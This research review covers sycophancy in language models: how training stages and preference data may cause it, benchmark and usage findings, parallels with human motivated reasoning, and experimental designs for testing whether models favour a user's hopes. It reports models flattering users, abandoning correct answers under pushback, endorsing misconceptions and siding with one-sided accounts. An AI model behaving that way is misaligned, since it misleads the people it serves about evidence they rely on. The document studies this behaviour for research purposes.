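# Training language models to scrutinize conclusions that favor the user's hopes

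## Background: how assistants come to tell people what they want to hear

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI model to agree with, flatter or please its user at the expense of accuracy. Researchers usually measure it by telling a model what the user believes and checking whether its answer changes. A user can also reveal which answer they hope for, which is weaker than stating a belief. Suppose a company tests a new checkout page against the old one. Each page gets 5,000 visitors, and 250 people buy something on the old page and 275 on the new one. A team member pastes these figures into a chat assistant, writes that everyone is hoping the new version won, and asks what the results show.

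The new page sold to 5.5% of its visitors and the old one to 5.0%, a 10% relative improvement. If the two pages were equally good, about one in four tests of this size would still show a difference at least this large in either direction. A careful analyst would therefore say that the test suggests the new page is better but doesn't settle the question. A sycophantic assistant could congratulate the team on the 10% improvement without mentioning the uncertainty, and every figure in its reply would be correct.

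The message about the checkout page contains an evident hope, which is a sign of what the user wants to be true, whether or not they believe it. The user wants to hear that the new version won, not that the test is inconclusive. Students who ask whether a proof is sound and patients who ask about a lump often give the same kind of sign. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people's hopes influence how they weigh evidence. When an assistant favors the conclusion a user hopes for, the first place to look for an explanation is its training.

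### How developers train an assistant

A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or write more questions.

Developers then train the model on many instructions paired with good responses. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, makes the base model behave like an assistant.

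The next stage uses comparisons. Crowdworkers, or increasingly other AI models, see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second network, the preference model or reward model, which scores responses. In reinforcement learning, the assistant writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring responses more likely. A shortcut called direct preference optimization trains the assistant directly on the compared pairs, without a separate reward model. Some developers add a last round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. Everything after pretraining is called post-training.

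Many current models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For the checkout page, the chain might contain the two purchase rates, an estimate of the chance variation, and deliberation about how to phrase the reply.

Sycophancy could enter at any of these points. Pretraining text is full of people who go along with one another, and fine-tuning examples tend to be warm. A crowdworker with a minute to choose between a hedged reading of the checkout test and a congratulatory one may well pick the congratulatory one.

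### The 2023 account: people reward agreement

The best-known explanation concerns that crowdworker. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In one experiment, they asked for comments on a mathematics solution, an argument or a poem, then asked again with an added sentence in which the user said they liked or disliked the text. The comments were more positive when the user said they liked it and more negative when they said they disliked it. This is close to the checkout case, since someone who likes an argument presumably wants to hear that it is good. In other experiments, a user's tentative suggestion of a wrong answer lowered accuracy by up to 27%, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user expressed doubt.

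To find a cause, the researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons collected by Anthropic, in terms of 23 features. One feature was truthfulness; another was whether the response matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then predicted which response people had chosen:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φᵢ is +1, 0 or −1 depending on which of the two responses has more of feature i, αᵢ is the weight that the regression fits to that feature, and σ converts the sum into a probability. The model predicted 71.3% of unseen choices correctly, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. However, no single feature moved the probability by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness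 also raised a response's chances of being chosen.

A second test used 266 misconceptions. For each one, the preference model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the error and a reply that corrected it. The endorsement scored higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the truthful reply, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

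In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found evidence that training on preferences only partly explains sycophancy. When they sampled up to 32 responses and kept the one that the preference model scored highest, two of their three measures of sycophancy went down. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but sycophancy was already present when that stage began. They inferred that pretraining and fine-tuning probably contributed too.

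### Later tests of each training stage

Later papers often repeated the claim about preferences without checking the earlier stages. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked those stages in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They chose three small open models whose developers publish a copy, called a checkpoint, after each stage of training, and ran three benchmarks on every checkpoint. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct mathematical or medical answer when the user argues against it. The Perez benchmark measures agreement with opinions on politics, philosophy and language research, where 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT measures whether advice on personal matters validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. The table gives each checkpoint's scores in per cent, where higher means more sycophantic.

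| Benchmark | Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
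| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine rows, the fine-tuned checkpoint's score is already at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four rows, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest late increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on opinions, came from the final round of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

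Yang and colleagues then looked at the training data. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal activations when it agrees with a user and when it disagrees. They confirmed that adding this difference, a direction in activation space, made replies more sycophantic, though only slightly in OLMo 3. Next, they measured how strongly each training example activated that direction. Fine-tuning and preference examples scored about the same in two of the three model families. But the fine-tuning stage had 7 to 43 times as many examples and included the four highest-scoring datasets in every family.

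The volume of training data is only a rough guide to each stage's influence, because the two stages adjust a model by different rules. Within the preference pairs, the chosen response activated the direction more than the rejected one in all three families, so preference training does push toward agreement to some degree. Tests on open models also can't fully isolate the effect of human preferences, because much of these models' fine-tuning text comes from larger commercial models that had already gone through preference training. The small models may have picked up a human taste for agreement from that text. The results are evidence against the preference stage as the main cause in these three pipelines, but much weaker evidence on whether human preferences matter further upstream.

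Another late-2026 study questions the usual score. Most experiments count how often a model changes its answer, and Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, point out that this count mixes the force of the user's claim with the firmness of the model's original answer. To separate them, they gave models multiple-choice questions and read off the probability of each option, with and without an added sentence such as "I think the answer is B". For questions that the model gets right unaided, they define

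gap₀ = log p₀(correct option) − log p₀(suggested wrong option)

push = gap₀ − gap(s)

where gap₀ is the lead of the correct option before the suggestion and gap(s) is the lead that remains after it. The suggested option can take over only if the push is at least as large as gap₀. Imagine a base model that favors the correct option by odds of 3 to 1, and its fine-tuned descendant, which favors it by 50 to 1. A suggestion that divides the odds by ten flips the first model and leaves the second at 5 to 1. By a count of changed answers the descendant looks more independent, although the user moved both equally.

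The researchers tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages, all of 7 to 8 billion parameters in the main experiments. Post-training multiplied the models' leads by roughly two to twenty, with no matching gain in accuracy. Every base model already deferred to a claim in the question and ranked sources, placing a professor above a stranger who is usually wrong. Ten such comparisons pointed the same way before and after post-training in 196 of 200 cases. Part of the effect is crude priming, since a sentence that mentioned an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement.

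The results were different when the user replied to the model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their correct answers. The released models gave up more than half of the answers they were unsure of, and between 6% and 52% of those they were most confident in. When the user named an alternative in this second message, post-trained models adopted it on 61 to 100% of questions, compared with 12 to 52% when the same sentence was in the original question. One released model, Qwen2.5 Instruct, still resisted more when it had been more confident, but for most of the others confidence made little difference. Yao and colleagues conclude that models learn to defer to a claim in the prompt during pretraining and to cave to an objection during post-training. In the checkout example, the team's hope is in the first message, and a protest at a lukewarm reading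 would be the objection. The experiments cover only single-letter answers without prior reasoning, so applying them to a written analysis of test data is a large extrapolation.

The two studies conflict over base models. In the table above, base models have the highest SycEval scores in every family, but Yao and colleagues found that they resist a bare objection. Differences in procedure probably explain much of this conflict. SycEval's rebuttals escalate from a simple objection to arguments with citations, and a second model grades the free-form replies. The two studies agree more about the later stages. Both find that preference training reduced caving in Tülu 3 and that caving grew from stage to stage in the OLMo line, though one used OLMo 2 and the other OLMo 3. What a developer puts into a training stage seems to matter more than which stage it is.

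Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) raise another difficulty in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, which is that agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. Their study, from Meta, counts only inappropriate agreement, in which a model endorses something that calls for correction or qualification. They applied this standard to three sets of human comparisons and measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF (which Sharma and colleagues had also analyzed), 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Ties were the most common outcome in all three, and the margin was often widest where the user's claim was valid.

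That weakens the idea that people simply like flattery, but doesn't rule it out. For invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the margin was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote for the response they prefer, and −2.3 in Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries to study diverse values. Whether preference data would teach a model to endorse a user's errors or to do the reverse therefore depends on the dataset.

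The same team ran an experiment on AI judges. They had a model write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. One rubric rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning under 20 of these rubrics, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% under rubrics that favored the opposite values. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values. However, the researchers had picked those values because they seemed likely to produce the effect, and 20 values drawn at random gave mixed results. A kindly worded rubric can evidently make a model more sycophantic, but the experiment did not measure how often this happens in commercial training.

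Their largest effect came from information given after training. Across 14 models, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini, while a profile of someone else made little difference. Training leaves a model with some tendency to agree, and information about the user, including an evident hope, then makes agreement more likely.

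None of the three studies trains a full assistant both with and without the suspect data, which would directly test where sycophancy comes from. Together, their evidence suggests that several stages of training contribute to it, rather than just one.

### How often it happens in real conversations

Sycophancy benchmarks are designed to provoke the behavior, so their percentages are a poor guide to how often it occurs in ordinary use. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives a better estimate for one kind of conversation. The company sampled a million conversations with its assistant Claude from March and April 2026. After filtering for unique users, it found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. It then used a Claude model to grade whether the assistant had pushed back where warranted, kept its position when challenged, praised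 in proportion to merit and spoken frankly.

The grader found sycophantic behavior in 9% of these conversations. The rate was 38% in conversations about spirituality and 25% in those about relationships. In the relationship cases, Claude often agreed that an absent partner or friend was in the wrong after hearing only one side of the story, or helped the user read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. The rate was also higher when users objected (18%) than when they didn't (9%), which fits the laboratory findings on pushback.

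The 9% figure covers requests for personal guidance, which make up about 6% of Claude's conversations, not requests to interpret a table of test results. It also comes from a company using its own model to grade its own product, although staff checked a small subset by hand.

Anthropic used the patterns it found to build training scenarios about relationships. It then tested newer models by having them continue real conversations in which an older Claude had already been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 showed half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance, and the rate fell in other domains too. Many things change between model versions, and Anthropic does not attribute the drop to the new scenarios alone. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the technical report released with the model in June 2026, likewise describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. Newer Claude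 models therefore seem less sycophantic, at least by Anthropic's own measures.

### What selective agreement does to the user

An assistant can mislead without a single false statement. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show this first with a piece of probability theory. A person has seen some initial data d₀ and tells a chatbot their current hypothesis, h*. An unbiased source would supply the next example, d₁, from the world as it is. A sycophantic source picks an example that would be likely if h* were true. The person takes it for independent evidence and updates by Bayes' rule:

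p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀)

The updated belief in any hypothesis, averaged over the hypotheses people might state and the examples they would then receive, equals the earlier belief, p(h | d₀), so people as a group learn nothing. Yet each person sees one example after another that fits h* and becomes surer of it. This happens even to an unbiased user who mistakenly assumes that the examples come from an impartial source. In the checkout case, an assistant asked for a closer look might report true figures for only the customer groups in which the new page did better, which would make the team more confident.

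In the experiment, 557 people did a variant of a classic reasoning puzzle. They saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. Over three rounds, they told a chatbot their guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and received another sequence that obeyed the rule. If someone guessed "increases by 2", a confirming chatbot might show 8-10-12 and a disconfirming one 2-8-14. Other participants received random even numbers, talked to a chatbot told to be enthusiastic, or talked to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with no instruction about which sequences to choose.

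Of the participants who saw random sequences, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used the uninstructed chatbot and 8.4% of those who used the chatbot built to confirm their guesses. The enthusiastic chatbot's users found it more often than the uninstructed chatbot's, at 11.8%, which suggests that the choice of examples matters more here than a flattering tone. Confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points with the uninstructed chatbot and fell by an average of 56.8 points with random sequences.

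Batista and Griffiths did not preregister the comparison between random sequences and the uninstructed chatbot, though the 23.6-point gap is far too large to be due to chance. The difference in discovery rates between confirming and disconfirming examples, 8.4% against 14.1%, could be due to chance. More people in the random condition also left before giving a final confidence rating. The puzzle was abstract and had no stakes, and participants had no reason to hope that the guesses they told the chatbot were right.

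## Motivated reasoning in people and its counterpart in models

Psychologists who study motivated reasoning give participants a reason to hope a conclusion is true, usually by tying it to their health, abilities or loyalties, and then observe how they handle the evidence. Researchers can test language models with similar experiments because users often reveal their hopes to a model, even though it may have none of its own.

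### Accuracy goals and directional goals

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes accuracy goals from directional goals, a distinction that much later work relies on. Kunda uses "motivation" for any wish or preference about how a piece of reasoning turns out. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right conclusion, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants a particular one. For example, an analyst has an accuracy goal if their bonus depends on forecasting sales correctly, and a directional goal if it depends on the new checkout page going live.

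Accuracy goals often improve reasoning. People who expect to justify their judgments to others consider more alternatives and rely less on first impressions. In experiments by Philip Tetlock, telling participants that they would have to justify their judgments helped if they were told before they saw the evidence, but not if they were told afterwards, just before they gave their judgments. The goal therefore seems to affect how people take in information.

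But wanting to be accurate helps only if a person has a better method and recognizes it as better. Kunda cites several studies, including one by Lord, Lepper and Preston, in which urging people to be accurate did not remove a bias. In another study, people who expected to have to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant details, apparently because they were thinking harder about everything.

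In Kunda's account, people with a directional goal try to build a case for their preferred conclusion that would convince a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they succeed. A student who wants to believe they will do well academically may recall more past successes than failures. The memories are real, but the student doesn't notice that the opposite wish would have brought up different ones. Psychologists call this the illusion of objectivity. A strong enough argument can still make people accept a conclusion they dislike.

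Kunda and the psychologist Arie Kruglanski disagree about how wishes affect reasoning. Kruglanski's model implies that people follow much the same line of reasoning whatever they want, but stop at different points. Kunda accepts that this happens and adds that a wish can also change which facts and rules people consult. In the checkout example, an analyst who sees the 10% improvement and never estimates the chance variation has stopped early. One who runs twenty analyses of the customer groups where the new page did well has worked hard but looked only for favorable evidence, so measuring effort would reveal only the first analyst's mistake.

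### The saliva test

Peter Ditto and David Lopez published a well-known demonstration of early stopping in 1992. According to Everyday Psych's *Facts*, a blog post that quotes their paper, the researchers told participants that a saliva test would reveal whether an enzyme called TAA put them at higher risk of pancreatic disorders. They had invented the enzyme, and the "chemically coated" test strip was yellow construction paper that could not change color. Half of the participants heard that an unchanged strip meant they were not at risk, and the other half heard that it meant they were at risk. The researchers then left each person alone for up to five minutes with a strip and a dish to spit into.

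In one experiment, every participant's test strip stayed yellow, which was good news for some and bad news for others. Most of those who got good news dipped the strip once, saw no change and waited for the researcher to return. Those who got bad news put the strip directly on their tongues, shook it, wiped it, blew on it and dipped it again, in one case 12 times. Some pocketed spare strips to repeat the test at home. According to a summary by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, which appears in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, those hoping for green also waited much longer before they accepted the result.

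The two groups therefore required different amounts of evidence. One group accepted that they were healthy after a single look, while the other looked at the same yellow paper several times without accepting that they were ill. The same researchers found a similar pattern when people judged a student's intelligence from unflattering information on cards, which they turned over one at a time until they reached a firm conclusion. Participants who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked the student kept turning, apparently hoping for more favorable information.

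A person may doubt a bad medical result because they hope it is wrong, but having always felt well also gives them grounds to doubt it. Psychologists had disagreed since the 1970s about whether biased evaluation comes from desires or from existing beliefs, and *Wishful Thinking* (Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross, 2011) calls this an important theoretical issue. *Motivated Mislearning* (Bolte and Fan, 2022) offers some evidence for desire. Participants received information about their own performance on an IQ test, some of it repeated from a single source. They generally underestimated how likely two identical signals were to be repeats, and the mistake was larger when the signals were flattering. This difference disappeared in a control treatment. Outside the laboratory, hopes and expectations are much harder to separate, because people often expect what they hope for.

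### "Can I believe this?" and "Must I believe this?"

Thomas Gilovich summarized these different standards in 1991 as two questions. People who want a claim to be true in effect ask "Can I believe this?", and the answer is usually yes, because nearly every claim has something in its favor. People who want it to be false ask "Must I believe this?", and the answer is usually no, because nearly every study has a flaw.

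*Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, 2002) tested whether the stricter question leads to better reasoning. The task is a logic puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7, and people must decide which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, since a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people overlook the 7 and choose the 4, although nothing behind the 4 could break the rule. Only about a fifth of people usually solve the puzzle. Paying them for a correct answer helps little, and telling them to look for violations helps only modestly.

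The researchers gave 44 Cornell undergraduates a questionnaire that made clear to each student whether they were high or low in "emotional lability", the strength and volatility of their emotions. Some students then considered the claim that, in a group of monks and rabbis, every man with low lability had died early. Others considered the same claim about men with high lability. They saw cards marked "low", "high", "early death" and "late death", each standing for one man, and chose two to turn over. Testing the claim about low lability requires turning over the "low" and "late death" cards. Because the claims were randomly assigned, roughly half of the students were testing one that implied their own early death.

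Of the 24 students who faced a threatening claim, 11 chose correctly (46%), compared with 2 of the 20 who faced a harmless one (10%). Nearly everyone picked the first card they needed. The threatened students did better because more of them also picked "late death", the card that could prove the claim wrong. With only 13 correct answers, the size of the effect is uncertain, but people who wanted to reject the rule also did better in a second study, which used a threatening stereotype.

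In this experiment, the students who distrusted the claim used the right method, and the others checked too little. People often describe unequal scrutiny as unfairness to bad news, but relaxing everyone's scrutiny to the level of the harmless condition would make the reasoning worse, even though it would make the treatment equal.

### Defining the counterpart in a model

In all of these experiments, the person who has the wish also does the reasoning, whereas in a chat the user has the wish and the assistant reasons. A closer human parallel is a consultant who knows which finding the client hopes to see. The consultant can slant the report even without personally caring about the result.

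The motive in motivated reasoning need not be a conscious aim, even in people. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Dan Kahan, who studies how group loyalties affect perception, warns that the everyday meaning of "motive" causes confusion on this point. He also treats motivated reasoning as a description of a process, which leaves open what need drives it and by what mechanism. Similarly, showing that a model's conclusions follow users' hopes would describe its behavior without explaining it, and would not imply that the model wants anything.

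A language model shows the counterpart of motivated reasoning if, given the same evidence, it reaches a conclusion more easily when the user hopes it is true. The difference could appear in the model's answer, its confidence in that answer or how much it checks.

The saliva test suggests how to look for this, because Ditto and Lopez kept the strip yellow and changed only what yellow meant. In the checkout example, an experimenter would write three versions of the team's message with identical figures. In one, the team hopes that the new page won. In another, it hopes that the old page won, perhaps because nobody wants the work of switching. The third mentions no hope. Since a model's replies vary from one run to the next, the experimenter would run each version many times and calculate

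answer shift = P(yes | e, hope for yes) − P(yes | e, hope for no)

where "yes" is the answer that the new page is better and e is the evidence in the message. Suppose a model declares the new page the winner in 60 of 100 runs when the team hopes for it, 30 when the team hopes for the old page and 35 when there is no stated hope. The shift is 30 points. The third version shows that 25 of those points come from the hope for the new page and only 5 from the hope for the old one.

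Comparing two opposite hopes also controls for wording, because both messages contain similar amounts of emotion and detail, while the message without a hope contains less of each. If both hopes raised the count from 35 to 60, the shift between them would be zero, and the model would be reacting to something the two messages share. This control matters because Yao and colleagues found that merely mentioning an option can make a model more likely to choose it.

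Confidence can be compared in the same way, using the probability the model gives each answer. Checking is harder to measure. The length of the chain of thought is a poor guide, because a long one may contain only reasons to accept the result. A better measure is the number of steps that could have overturned the conclusion, as turning over the 7 could in the card puzzle. For the checkout page, these steps might include estimating how much the results vary by chance or confirming that visitors were randomly assigned to the two pages. The people counting the steps should not know which hope the message contained.

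If the figures contain no errors, a model that checks them only when the news is unwelcome will still give the correct answer every time. An experimenter can expose this uneven checking by planting an error, such as two swapped columns, that makes the new page look better in one dataset and worse in another. A model that checks unevenly would find the error more often when the false result disappoints the user.

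This test is easier to run on models than on people. Ditto and Lopez had to compare different groups, because people would remember the first saliva test when they took the second. An experimenter can give the same model each version without it remembering the others. The experimenter can also state a hope and a belief separately, which helps with the problem that Bastardi and colleagues describe.

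### Beliefs, instructions and yes-saying

A user's stated belief, such as "I think it is A", may differ from what the user hopes is true. A product manager might write "I think the new page won, and I'm delighted" or "I think the old page won, and I'm dreading telling the team". In the second message, agreeing with the user and pleasing the user call for different answers. Pairing each belief with each hope gives four messages, and comparing the model's answers to them shows how much the belief and the hope each affect what it says.

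An instruction to take a side is a different case. If the team asks for the strongest case that the new page is better, a good assistant will give a one-sided reply without presenting it as a verdict. Giving the same reply to someone who asked what the figures show would be a fault. After getting the argument, an experimenter can check for this fault by asking for an impartial assessment in a new conversation.

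A model might also tend to say yes. People answering surveys often agree with whatever statement a question contains, and one estimate of the effect is around 10%. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for this tendency with classification tasks based on legal documents. A neutral question offered two labels, such as "valid" and "void" for a clause. Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, or whether the model agreed or disagreed that it was.

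In English, all five models accepted the first label less often when asked a plain yes/no question. GPT-4o rejected it on 37% of items when choosing between two labels and on 63% when asked yes or no. Braun concludes that the models lean toward the word "no", whether it signals agreement or disagreement.

The counts could also reflect a tendency to reject the first label. When the question was "Do you disagree?", all five models answered "yes" more often than their neutral choices implied, which again meant rejecting that label. Neither interpretation suggests that the models generally tend to agree, and the German and Polish results showed no clear pattern. Even so, wording had a large effect. A test of whether models favor the user's hopes should therefore ask both "Did the new page do better?" and "Did the old page do better?", so that pleasing the user sometimes requires a yes and sometimes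 a no.

### A model's own optimism

An assistant could also favor good news whatever the user wants. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, set out to measure this in 16 models. They wrote 60 scenarios about matters such as exams, business projects and health. For each one, a model estimated the chance of success and, in a separate question, the chance of failure. The two answers should add up to 100. The researchers scored the discrepancy as

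Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

and averaged it over the scenarios. The average was positive for 14 models, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. It was negative for Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7). Cho and Koshiyama call the first group optimistic and the second pessimistic. When a scenario stated the true rate, every model repeated it and the discrepancy vanished.

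Skew measures whether a model overstates or understates the chance of whichever outcome the question names, so those labels don't fit it. Its formula simplifies to P(success) + P(failure) − 100, which stays the same if the two answers are swapped. A model that answers 70% for success and 40% for failure scores +10, and so does one that answers 40% for success and 70% for failure. An optimistic model whose answers sum to 100%, such as 90% for success and 10% for failure, scores zero.

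GPT-5.4-mini has one of the highest scores, +13.1, but its average estimates were 57.3% for success and 55.8% for failure. Cho and Koshiyama describe this as inflation of both estimates, not directional optimism. Sonnet 4.6 averaged 43.4% for success and 48.9% for failure, which leans toward the bad outcome. The scenarios are invented and have no known outcomes, so these averages can't show whether Sonnet is too pessimistic.

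The same difficulty affects their test for sycophancy. They changed the scenarios from "a person" to "you" or "your friend". Skew moved by less than two points in the two models they tested, so they concluded that sycophancy was not the cause. But a model that flatters the user would presumably raise its estimate of success and lower its estimate of failure, and the two changes would cancel out in the sum. The word "you" also puts the model, not the user, in the scenario, and none of the versions includes a stated hope.

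The paper does show, by comparing base models with the chat versions made from them, that post-training changes how models handle such paired questions. Skew fell in all five Qwen model pairs and rose in all four Llama model pairs, which fits the earlier evidence that a developer's training recipe matters.

Comparing the model's answers to the three messages is enough to separate general optimism from the influence of the user's hopes. If a model calls the new page the winner in 60 of 100 runs under every version, it may be biased toward good news or toward new things, but the user's hope has not affected it. Measuring optimism itself would require events with known outcomes, so that researchers could check whether the model's errors favor good outcomes.

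### Sycophancy as a departure from Bayes' rule

A user's belief raises a problem that a habit of wording does not, which is that a rational listener may learn from it. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, try to separate learning from deference. They first ask a model how likely an outcome X is, then how likely a piece of evidence E would be if X were true and if it were false. From these answers, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the model ought to reach after seeing the evidence:

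P*(X | E) = P(E | X) P(X) / [P(E | X) P(X) + P(E | not X) (1 − P(X))]

Suppose a model assigns X a 50% probability and rates the evidence as twice as likely if X is true as if X is false. After seeing the evidence, it should raise its probability to 67%. If it answers 80% instead, it has updated more than its own estimates justify. This check doesn't require a known correct answer, so it can be used for moral questions and forecasts.

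To isolate the user's influence, the researchers ask for the final probability in three ways. One prompt contains no opinion, another states that a named third person believes X, and a third states that the user believes it. If opinions are simply evidence, the third person's should count for something too. The extra movement when the same belief comes from the user is the measure of sycophancy. Atwell and colleagues express it as a change in log odds:

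extra shift = log odds(X | E, user believes X) − log odds(X | E, third person believes X)

Small and mid-sized models were tested on predicting how conversations would end and judging whether actions were moral and whether behavior was acceptable in a given country. With the simplest way of asking for probabilities, the average extra shift ranged from 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.16 for the smallest Llama model. These shifts multiply the odds by about 1.07 and 3.2.

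A simple comparison with and without the user's belief would have made GPT-4o mini and the 3-billion-parameter Llama model look fairly similar, with total shifts of 0.40 and 0.55. In the control, where a third person held the belief, GPT-4o mini still shifted by 0.32. The Llama model hardly shifted, so almost all of its movement depended on the user being the one who held the belief.

Sycophancy sometimes moved a model closer to the probability that Bayes' rule implied. The user's belief generally pushed the model further toward X, which increased the error if the model had already moved too far and usually reduced it if the model had moved too little. Atwell and colleagues describe the improvement as being right for the wrong reason, because the model got closer to the correct update through social pressure.

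A weakness of the method is that its ideal probability, P*(X | E), ignores everyone's opinion, so the error score gives the user's belief no value as evidence. The comparison with a third person helps, but a user often knows more about their own case than a stranger with a random first name does.

Bayes' rule can also indicate how much a hope should matter:

odds of X after the hope = odds of X before × P(user expresses the hope | X) / P(user expresses the hope | not X)

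Nearly everyone who finds a lump hopes it is harmless, whether or not it is. The last fraction is therefore close to 1, and the hope should barely change the estimate. Most hopes are probably like this. A stated belief usually carries more information, because people tend to base beliefs at least partly on evidence.

### How loosely researchers use the word

Few studies make all of these distinctions. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviors they covered. They separated responses to the user's position from responses to the user as a person, and open behavior, such as praise, from subtler behavior, such as leaving things out. Forty-four papers studied open agreement with factual errors, 16 covered selective evidence or framing that favors a user's opinion, and only five covered responses that protect the user's feelings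 through reassurance or avoidance. Some papers fell into several groups.

These differences affect how sycophantic a model appears. SycEval, which uses rebuttals, ranked Gemini as the most sycophantic of the models it tested, while ELEPHANT, which uses requests for personal advice, ranked it as the least. Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 researchers, 94% of whom agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but respondents disagreed widely about which of 24 described behaviors were sycophantic.

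A user's evident hope doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. It is not a position, since the user may hope for one conclusion and believe the opposite, and an assistant can cater to it without praising or comforting anyone. The closest category is selective evidence, but that concerns the user's opinions. A model may therefore score well on a standard sycophancy benchmark without being tested on whether it checks welcome conclusions less carefully.

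### Human studies repeated on models

*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four studies of political motivated reasoning on ten models. The original studies had 8,558 participants in total and concerned policies such as oil drilling, tax cuts and an energy law. In the energy study, some participants were told that they would later have to justify their party affiliation, which made them more likely to side with their party. Others were told that they would have to justify their opinion, which was meant to encourage accuracy. The models received the same texts and questions, with no assigned persona.

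The researchers then compared people's and models' average responses across conditions, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation. Nine models answered enough questions in at least one study to be compared. Their average correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.42, and the highest in any single study was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law. The tenth model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, left too many questions unanswered in all four studies. Only three models answered enough questions in every study. Pate and colleagues conclude that models without a persona don't reproduce human motivated reasoning. Their conclusion didn't change when, for some models and studies, they requested explanations or assigned demographic profiles.

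This result is weak evidence about whether models favor a user's hopes. The prompts tried to give the model a motive of its own by appealing to party loyalties that it may not have, and none described a user who hoped that the energy law was a good one. A model could therefore show no motivated reasoning on this test and still slant its answers toward what a user hopes is true.

The comparison also covers the whole pattern of responses across conditions, so a model might differ from people because it judges the arguments differently, even if some of the motivational prompts affected it. The many missing answers add to the uncertainty. A direct test would keep the policy and arguments the same and change only the conclusion the user hopes to hear.

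### Hard cases

Sometimes the hoped-for answer is true. If each checkout page had received 50,000 visitors with the same purchase rates, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance, and a good assistant would tell the team that the new page sold more. Neither Bhattacharjee and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues count such agreement as sycophancy. But a true answer doesn't show that the hope had no effect, because the model might have given the same answer with 5,000 visitors. To find out, the experimenter has to compare the model's replies when the hope changes and check whether it still notices when the evidence is weak.

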